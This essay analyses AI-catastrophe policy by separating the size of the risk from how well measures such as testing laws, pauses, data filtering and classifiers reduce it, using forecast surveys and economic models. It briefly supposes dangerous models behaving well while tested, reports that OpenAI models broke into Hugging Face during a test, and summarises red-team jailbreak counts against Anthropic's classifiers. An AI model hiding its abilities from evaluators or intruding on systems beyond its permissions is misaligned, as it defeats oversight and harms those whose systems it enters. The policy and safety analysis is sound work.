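# Disputes over how large AI risk is and disputes over whether policies reduce it

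## Two questions about an AI policy

Governments and AI companies have adopted or debated many measures to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Some are technical, such as training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents. Others are legal, such as required safety tests before release, export controls on advanced chips, or a moratorium on training the largest models. Arguments over these measures often start with the question of how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Every proposal also raises a second question, which is how much it would reduce that risk.

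A hypothetical law would require an outside safety test of every frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day) before the developer may release it. An economist opposes the law because she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in ten thousand, which she thinks is too low to justify the cost and delay. A security researcher puts the chance at one in five but also opposes the law. He expects a dangerous model to behave well while it is being tested, and he thinks the worst damage could happen inside the company before any release. Proof that AI is far more dangerous than the economist believes might change her mind, but the researcher already thinks the danger is high. He might change his mind if shown proof that the tests catch dangerous models. That proof wouldn't sway the economist, who thinks the risk is too small to justify testing. A supporter of the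 law who also puts the chance at one in five agrees with the researcher about the danger but disagrees with him about whether the test would reduce it.

### The terms

A *measure* is any policy or practice meant to reduce AI risk, such as the testing law. The *baseline risk* is the probability of a stated catastrophe over a stated period if nobody adopts the measure. For example, it might be a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 if the testing law fails in parliament. A percentage is incomplete as a baseline risk unless it comes with the catastrophe, the period and the measure that is assumed to be missing.

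*Efficacy* is the share of the baseline risk that a measure removes in practice. If the risk is *r*₀ without the measure and *r*₁ with it, efficacy is (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / *r*₀. A testing law that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% has an efficacy of 20%. Efficacy can also be zero or negative.

A measure can fall short in several ways. *Tractability* is whether the measure would reduce the risk if people carried it out as designed. The testing law fails on this count if a dangerous model passes even when honest testers do everything the law requires. *Enforceability* is whether those bound by the measure would comply, and whether others could detect and correct violations. The law fails on this count if a developer can train and use a model in secret. *Backfire* is an increase in risk that the measure itself causes, as when a hospital or an army stops monitoring a model because it has a pass certificate.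 A measure can reduce some risk and also backfire, so its efficacy is the reduction minus the increase.

### What a p(doom) leaves open

People in these arguments usually quote a "p(doom)", a person's probability of AI catastrophe. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term has suddenly become mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Whether that figure is a baseline risk depends on what Hubinger expects governments and companies to do during that decade, which the number alone doesn't show.

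A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, uses an asteroid to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, and everybody was confident that a space mission would deflect it, the probability of impact would be close to zero. Cancelling the mission for that reason would be absurd, since the probability would be low only because of the mission.

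With AI the same mistake is harder to spot. Suppose, in an invented example, that one forecaster puts the risk at 20% without the testing law and 4% with it, and gives the law a 75% chance of passing. Her p(doom) is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. Her colleague also reports 8%, but he thinks the risk is the same whether or not the law passes. She therefore puts the law's efficacy at 80% and he puts it at zero. When deciding about the law, she should use a baseline risk of 20%, not 8%. In general, p(doom) = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀, where *q* is the chance that the measure goes ahead and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the risks with and without it, so p(doom) alone is not enough to work out the other three values.

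Real forecasts contain this mixture. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that some panel members, in explaining their estimates of an AI catastrophe, expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before the death toll grew that large, so their estimates already included a policy response. The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's risk figures therefore presumably average over futures with and without such restrictions, in proportions that differ from one member to the next.

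Some other estimates come with an explicit condition. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). This is close to a baseline for regulation as a whole, but it is the wrong baseline for the testing law alone, because a parliament that rejects the law may still pass other regulation.

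Small changes of wording might also matter, though the evidence is unclear. The organisers of a public event at Harvard took a question about extinction from a survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, their audience gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who had answered the original. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one of several possible causes, including that the audience had chosen to come, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the word caused.

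The comment about the asteroid ends by arguing that AI has no clean "no mitigation" baseline, because getting a system to do what its user wants is part of making a good product, and companies would work on it without any thought of catastrophe. That is a fair objection to imagining a world with no safety effort at all. But deciding on one measure only requires imagining the world without that measure, with the companies' commercial work, existing laws and any likely substitute left in place. This still takes guesswork, but only the kind involved in any policy appraisal.

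### How far the estimates spread

The best-known attempt to collect such probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and their 75th percentile was 1%.

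Both sides were answering the same question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially move either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up on the questions that had since come due, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe.

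The LEAP panel gave newer figures between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about an event less severe than extinction, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for the unconditional probability and for the probability under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers; in the "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines the institute's medians for the two scenarios with the unconditional medians, which appear in Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg story (2026).

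| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The median expert's and median superforecaster's forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of about two, while the median expert's forecast varies by a factor of five depending on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The panel answered before late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so forecasts in a new round might well be higher.

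The definition of the event affects the forecasts even more than the speed does. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70%, higher than the median expert's 62%. The same experts gave 2% for the loss of a tenth of humanity by that date.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median probability given was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of the researchers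 gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. The sample probably underweights staff at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew names from.

In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard on which an ensemble of AI models estimates catastrophic risks. According to Harford, it puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, close to the human panel's estimates. Most of the numbers that make headlines are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades alongside the panel's medians, and attributes that figure to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has said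 about 50%, without specifying a period. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added in the same interview that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

Some of this spread comes from comparing estimates of different things, such as 70% for three unregulated years and 2.4% for the whole century. The tournament showed that there is also some real disagreement.

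### Asking about the measure

Few of these figures cover the effect of a countermeasure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to estimating this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no further AI-specific mitigations, so this scenario is close to the baseline for judging a package of new measures. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the published list of the five most severe risks, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

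The study counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while LEAP's bar is a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people), so the two sets of percentages cannot be compared directly. The fall from 18 risks to five does not measure how well the mitigations work, because a risk that slips from 11% to 9% drops off the list just as one that vanishes does. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference line for comparison, not as a threshold with any meaning of its own. The second scenario assumes that somebody implements the mitigations, so it bears on tractability but not on enforceability. It also concerns a bundle of mitigations, so a legislator cannot use it to tell whether the testing law is one of the parts that work.

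That legislator's problem suggests that many choices about AI policy depend less on the probability of catastrophe than on what a specific measure would do. A measure with a given cost and positive efficacy has a *break-even risk*, the baseline risk at which its expected benefit equals its cost. Two people whose risk estimates are both above that point should both want the measure, even if one says 5% and the other 50%. Their dispute about the danger is then not a *decision-relevant disagreement*, meaning one whose resolution would change which option they choose. A dispute about whether the measure works at all could easily be decision-relevant.

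The AI Impacts survey offers weak evidence for this. About half the researchers put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, yet when asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The evidence is weak because the totals would be the same if the third who prefer a slower pace were also the third most worried about the risk. In that case, disagreement about the size of the risk would explain the split.

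Narayanan and Kapoor take the stronger position that probabilities of AI extinction should not inform public policy at all, which they repeated in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). The claim about measures does not depend on that position. One can accept every number in the table and still hold that, for many proposals, the numbers all fall on the same side of the break-even risk. The claim would fail if most current proposals had break-even risks between the median superforecaster's 2.4% and the median AI researcher's 10%, because the choice would then depend on how large the danger is.

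## How risk size and efficacy combine in a decision

Let *p* be the baseline risk, *e* the efficacy of a measure, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by *p* × *e*, so its expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*. It is worth adopting if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the break-even risk, *C* / (*e* × *L*). Two people who disagree only about *p* will choose differently only if the break-even risk lies between their estimates. Similarly, two people who disagree only about *e* will choose differently only if the break-even efficacy, *C* / (*p* × *L*), lies between their estimates.

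*C* must include everything people give up for the measure, including delayed products, minus any benefits unrelated to catastrophe. If those benefits are at least as large as what people give up, the break-even risk is zero. A measure that raises the risk fails the test whenever *C* is positive, however large *p* is.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical legislators, Ada and Ben, agree about everything except the baseline risk, which Ada puts at 0.5% and Ben at 5%. The testing law would cost 0.01% of *L*. If its efficacy is 10%, the break-even risk is 0.01% / 10% = 0.1%, which is below both estimates, so both vote for it. If dangerous models nearly always pass the test, so the efficacy is only 0.1%, the break-even risk is 10% and both vote against it. Their tenfold disagreement about the risk makes no difference in either case, because their votes depend on the efficacy.

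A two-year pause on training the largest models would cost more, say 0.2% of *L*. With an efficacy of 10%, its break-even risk is 2%. In this case, Ben votes for the pause and Ada votes against it because they disagree about the size of the risk.

| Measure | Cost (share of *L*) | Efficacy | Break-even risk | Ada (0.5%) | Ben (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law, tests often work | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | For | For |
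| Testing law, tests rarely work | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | Against | Against |
| Two-year pause | 0.2% | 10% | 2% | Against | For |

Ada and Ben disagree about a policy only if its efficacy falls between their break-even efficacies. For the testing law, Ben's is 0.2% and Ada's is 2%, and for the pause they are 4% and 40%. The top of each range is ten times the bottom because Ben's risk estimate is ten times Ada's, and a bigger dispute about the risk would widen the range. The economist and the security researcher who opposed the testing law earlier put the risk at 0.01% and 20%, which are 2,000 times apart. At this cost, the economist would need the law to remove all of the risk, while the security researcher would need it to remove only 0.05%, so for two people that far apart, the size of the risk matters for almost any measure.

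People who disagree about the size of the risk often disagree about a policy's efficacy too, and then only the product *p* × *e* matters. Suppose Ben thinks the testing law's efficacy is 0.1% and Ada thinks it is 10%. Ben expects the law to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, and Ada expects a reduction of 0.05 points. If the law costs 0.01% of *L*, Ada votes for it and Ben votes against it, although he thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as she does.

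### Putting a value on the loss

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on *L* the way American agencies do for road safety, by multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death). They project that a package of spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They also project that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

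A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still enough for the package to pass the cost-benefit test.

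In the rule, *L* is about $646 trillion, and the package costs about 0.06% of that. Shulman and Thornley start from a baseline risk of 1.85% over the decade, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is an efficacy of about 5.4%, compared with a break-even efficacy of about 3.3%. The margin is fairly thin, but the assumptions behind it are deliberately cautious. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1.

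The weak point is the 0.1 figure. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The thought experiment makes the claim vivid, but no measurement supports it. They list published estimates of the baseline risk from several sources, but offer only their own judgment on efficacy.

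AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. With the same value of *L*, that money needs to lower the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. The required efficacy is about 0.15% for someone who puts the decade's AI risk at 1%, and 1.5% for someone who puts it at 0.1%. At this low a cost, the main question for both people is whether the money would reduce the risk at all.

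Raising *L* also lowers the break-even risk. Some philosophers count the loss of all future generations in the loss from extinction, which makes *L* enormous and pushes the break-even risk close to zero for any measure that helps even slightly. Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their case partly for this reason, since a government that gave them full weight would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. A measure with zero efficacy, however, is not justified at any value of *L*.

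### How much to spend

A government that funds safety work has to decide how much to spend, not just yes or no as Ada and Ben did. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones (2025), offers the most explicit model of that decision. It begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

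In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and mitigation. At the end of a period of *T* years there is a single extinction risk, which is lower the more the person has spent. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. Jones rearranges that condition into a formula with three factors:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

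Here *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the extinction risk, and *V* is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, *V* is about 180. *η*, *δ* and *V* correspond to *e*, *p* and *L* in the simple rule, except that they apply to the last dollar of spending instead of a whole measure.

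For a rough lower bound, Jones sets *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. He justifies the 0.01 by saying it "seems plausible".

The full model needs an assumption about how risk responds to money. Jones uses this function (with the population set to one):

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

The *e* in this function is the mathematical constant 2.718, not efficacy. With no spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of that risk, so (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ remains even after infinite spending. *α* sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones interprets *α* using *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on it. If *ξ* is 0.5, the first year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, the second removes half of the removable risk that is left, and so on.

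His baseline has an extinction risk of 1%, half of it removable, with *ξ* at 0.5 and a period of ten years. It gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, an efficacy of 33%.

The rough calculation gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP and the full model gives 15.8%, although both start from an extinction risk of 1%. The difference comes from *η*, which is 0.01 in the rough version and 0.275 at the baseline solution. Readers who accept Jones's estimate of the risk can therefore reach budgets that differ almost ninefold, depending on how much they assume the spending would reduce it.

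Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The efficacies in the last column follow from his results.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% | 33% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | 22% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | 40% |
| 20% of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93% | 7% |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8 | 0.39% | 61% |
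| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% | 43% |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% | 22% |
| A life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% | 38% |
| Five years until the risk | 16.9 | 0.78% | 22% |
| Twenty years until the risk | 10.2 | 0.62% | 38% |
| One future generation counted | 29.5 | 0.56% | 44% |

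The initial risk and the share of it that money can remove affect spending only through their product, *φδ*₀. Halving either one therefore changes spending by the same amount.

The speed *ξ* has a different effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the best budget to 7.2% of GDP, but raising it to 0.8 also cuts the budget, to 12.5%. More effective mitigation removes most of the removable risk early, so further spending achieves less. The size of the budget someone favours is therefore a poor guide to how effective they think mitigation is, since a small budget can reflect a belief either that spending would achieve little or that a small amount would be enough.

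The threshold argument also applies less to setting a budget than to voting on a law, because when some spending is worthwhile, the right amount still depends on *p*. Two legislators who disagree tenfold about the risk can vote the same way, but in Jones's model, halving the risk roughly halves the budget.

### When the model recommends spending nothing

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar isn't worth it. In Jones's approximation this happens when

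*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk entirely, as a share of a year's GDP. At the baseline *W* is 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. Making either *φ* or *ξ* five times smaller brings it down to 0.6, and then the best budget is zero. An initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1% has the same result.

This condition is the break-even rule for the first dollar. With the other baseline values and without the approximation, the break-even risk is about 0.24%. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for AI extinction are about 0.05% per decade for the superforecasters and 0.4% for the AI experts. The break-even risk lies between them, so at Jones's baseline some spending is worthwhile under the experts' median but none is under the superforecasters'. If money can remove less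 than about three tenths of the risk, no spending is worthwhile under either median. Spreading the forecasts evenly is crude, since the forecasters didn't say when in the century the danger would come, but it gives a case where the size of the risk could determine whether to spend.

Jones deals with his uncertainty by running the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the removable share anywhere from 0 to 1, and *ξ* anywhere from 0 to 0.99. The value of life and the length of the period vary too. On average the best budget is 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the runs it is at least 1%, and in 33.1% it is zero.

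When the initial risk can go as high as 10%, average spending rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%. Most of those zero-spending runs presumably result from mitigation that barely works, because only about one draw in forty now has an initial risk below 0.24%.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Jones chose. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for the removable share reflects ignorance about what mitigation can do, but it also sets the average at one half. Someone who thought most safety spending was nearly useless would shift the distribution towards zero and get many more runs in which the best budget is zero. The ranges also exclude the possibility that spending does harm, because neither *φ* nor *ξ* can be negative, so extra spending doesn't raise the risk in any of the 10 million runs. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded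 by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) asked how much risk reduction per dollar the model assumes, and pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse.

### The discussant's objections

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a conference. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023), are dated two years before the paper, presumably by mistake. He calls the paper "admirably bold" and says economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data, but he doubts much of what goes into the model.

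One doubt is about what the money would buy. The deaths and economic costs of the pandemic were both fairly clear, whereas with AI the risk is more speculative and the nature of the investment is less clear. Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, since most of the mitigation proposals he looked at would affect development too. Jones's baseline budget would be roughly sixteen times all AI investment, which Lashkari put at about 1% of American GDP. If mitigation mainly means building AI more slowly, its cost is lost growth, and a model of dollars spent on safety may badly misstate *C*.

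In his slides, he also questions the survey of AI researchers behind Jones's risk figures, because framing and overconfidence may distort the answers. He quotes Dietterich, a former president of the AI research association AAAI, who complains that the survey concentrates on how much to worry instead of on careful risk analysis and policies to reduce the relevant risks. That complaint is close to the distinction between *p* and *e*. It could also be made about Jones's paper, since Jones can cite a survey for the size of the risk but has no equivalent for *φ* or *ξ*.

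Lashkari also points out that the model averages over the possible risks, whereas a cautious government might prefer the option that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. This caution can favor spending more if only the size of the danger is in doubt. But if the plausible assumptions include a high risk that no amount of money can reduce, that is the worst case at every level of spending, and the cautious choice is to spend nothing. He adds that in the model the government decides once, in advance, while real governments would learn about the danger over time and could adjust.

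### The price of removing a risk completely

Other economists have reached far larger numbers than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and ends up making society's main decisions. If the AI's goals match human interests and continue to do so, the economy grows enormously, an outcome they call "cornucopia". If the goals don't match, humanity dies out. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up every year, forever, to guarantee cornucopia instead of facing the risk of extinction.

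Growiec and Prettner estimate that avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption, assuming 30% annual growth, a 3% discount rate and fairly low risk aversion. They compare such figures with present spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of GDP, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal".

The comparison leaves out efficacy. The 87.5% is what it would be worth spending to cut the risk from 10% to zero, which safety research may not be able to do however much is spent. Under their equations, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% is worth about 20% of consumption a year, and lowering it to 9.9% is worth about 2%. Even 2% is far more than anyone spends now, so their conclusion holds even if efficacy is low, provided the spending lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points and one accepts the assumption of 30% growth forever. Jones accounts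 for the limits of mitigation in his model, which is why his budgets are so much smaller and some are zero.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk the planner would accept to develop this kind of AI. They assume that not developing it has an efficacy of 100%, so the answer is the break-even risk for that choice. With moderately high risk aversion, which they consider realistic, the planner should go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With the lower risk aversion used for the 87.5% figure, the limit is about 45%. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% and that not building the AI would remove all of it could still choose differently because they value extra wealth differently.

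### What an answer is worth

Governments can also pay for research before they decide. The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after learning the results instead of before. It is zero if every possible result would lead to the same choice.

The pause costs 0.2% of *L* and has an efficacy of 10%, so it breaks even at a baseline risk of 2%. A legislator who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5% has an average estimate of 2.75%, so she votes for the pause, with an expected net benefit of 0.275% − 0.2% = 0.075% of *L*. If she could learn the true risk first, she would vote for the pause only if the risk was 5%, for a net benefit of 0.3% of *L*. If it was 0.5%, she would reject the pause and gain nothing, so her expected net benefit before learning the risk would be 0.15% of *L*. Learning the true risk before voting is therefore worth the difference, 0.075% of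 *L*, which is more than a third of what the pause costs.

For the testing law, by contrast, learning the efficacy is worth more than learning the risk. If the efficacy is known to be 10%, the law is worth its cost at either level of risk, so learning which level is right has no value. Now suppose the efficacy is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The average is 5.05%, which puts the break-even risk at about 0.2%, so the legislator should still vote for the law at either level of risk and has no reason to pay for a better estimate of the risk. But if she thinks the risk is 0.5%, learning the efficacy would be worth nearly half the cost of the law, because half the time it would save her from adopting a nearly useless law. If she thinks the risk is 5%, it would still be worth a quarter of the cost.

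These figures are upper limits, since no real study gives a certain answer. The cost and quality of the research matter too. Another forecasting tournament, for instance, may be worth little even when knowing the true number would change a vote, since the last one barely shifted either side's views.

Aryeh Englander, who works on ways to estimate AI risk, turns this logic into a procedure in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*. An analyst first works out the p(doom) thresholds at which the choice would change, then collects models and expert judgments to get a rough range of plausible values. If the whole range falls between two neighbouring thresholds, the analysis can stop. In his example, if the choice would be the same for any p(doom) between 0.1 and 0.9, and every plausible estimate is in that range, the analyst doesn't need a more precise number.

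If the range crosses a threshold, the analyst considers whether more research would be worth its cost. If so, the analyst splits the question into smaller ones, puts each to the people who know most about it, and repeats the test for each part. Englander warns that splitting a question well can take a lot of time and money, and that finding out where experts disagree is often hard.

He also admits that setting the thresholds is much harder than describing them. One reason, as the break-even formula shows, is that each threshold depends on efficacy. For the testing law, the threshold is 0.1% or 10%, depending on how well the tests work. An analyst who noticed only that risk estimates fall between those two numbers might commission more research on p(doom), although the calculation above shows that research on the tests would be worth more. Englander's first step therefore requires an estimate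 of how effective the measure would be.

The two estimates may also be linked. Suppose the analyst thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, the risk is 5% and the tests have an efficacy of 0.1%. In the other, the risk is 0.5% and the efficacy is 10%. Multiplying the average risk by the average efficacy gives an expected reduction of about 0.14 percentage points, but calculating the reduction in each case and then averaging gives 0.0275 points, about a fifth as much. If AI is most dangerous in the situations where tests fail, multiplying separate estimates of risk and efficacy will overstate the law's benefit.

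## Tractability: whether a measure works when carried out

Whether the testing law is worth its cost depends heavily on how often the tests catch dangerous models, so anyone voting on it needs evidence about the tests. For most safeguards, the available evidence is about what a model does in a laboratory, which is only indirectly related to the probability of a catastrophe.

### From a safeguard to a lower risk

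A safeguard first changes a model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse questions about nerve agents. The refusal then has to limit what someone can do, which it won't if the same answer is in a textbook. That limit has to make the harm less frequent, which depends on how many people want to cause it and what other obstacles they face.

Suppose a company's filter blocks 95% of the requests its chatbot gets for help with a biological weapon. Half of the people it blocks get equally good help from an unprotected model, and AI help accounts for half of the risk of a biological attack. The filter's efficacy is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%, but a test of the chatbot would measure only the 95%.

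Developers can run that test in weeks on their own computers, which is probably the main reason so much of the evidence is of this kind. Finding out what people can do takes volunteers, a laboratory and months of work, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen.

Measuring directly whether a safeguard makes catastrophes rarer would take centuries. If a safeguard halves the annual chance of a man-made epidemic from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises from 90% to 95%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguard works. Someone who started with even odds that it works would need about 600 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

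### Removing knowledge from the training data

One way to stop a model from explaining dangerous biology is to leave that material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the unfiltered text for one model and, for the others, versions without documents that looked relevant to biological weapons.

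The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which cut about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version applied the same rule in that phase, but in a shorter final phase it passed the flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

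The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The filtering had no visible effect on their general knowledge.

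The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot monitor them after release.

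The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question, so O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need other defences too. The test questions are also only a stand-in for the ability to help with a weapon. The result may not hold for a far larger model, which might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology still in its training data.

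The same team also tried a promising idea, adding false information about the dangerous topics to the training text. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models better at guessing on this kind of test. If so, the higher scores aren't evidence that the models became more dangerous, and a test score can be a poor measure of danger.

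### Blocking dangerous answers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also check conversations as they happen. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, describe one such system at the company in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second model that uses more. The system combines the two scores to determine whether to block the answer.

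Anthropic paid testers to look for ways past the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found one such method, which did not work for all eight questions.

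With the previous generation of classifiers, testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, so the rate fell from 0.019 per thousand attempts to 0.005. This almost fourfold drop rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, testers would find between three and four vulnerabilities in that many attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence for an improvement look stronger than it is, since testers build on what they have already tried. Combining the two kinds of detector also did better in a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, so the improvement may well be real.

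The result also depends on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the paid programme found general ways around an intermediate version, with substantial effort. The number of failures per thousand attempts is therefore not a forecast of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

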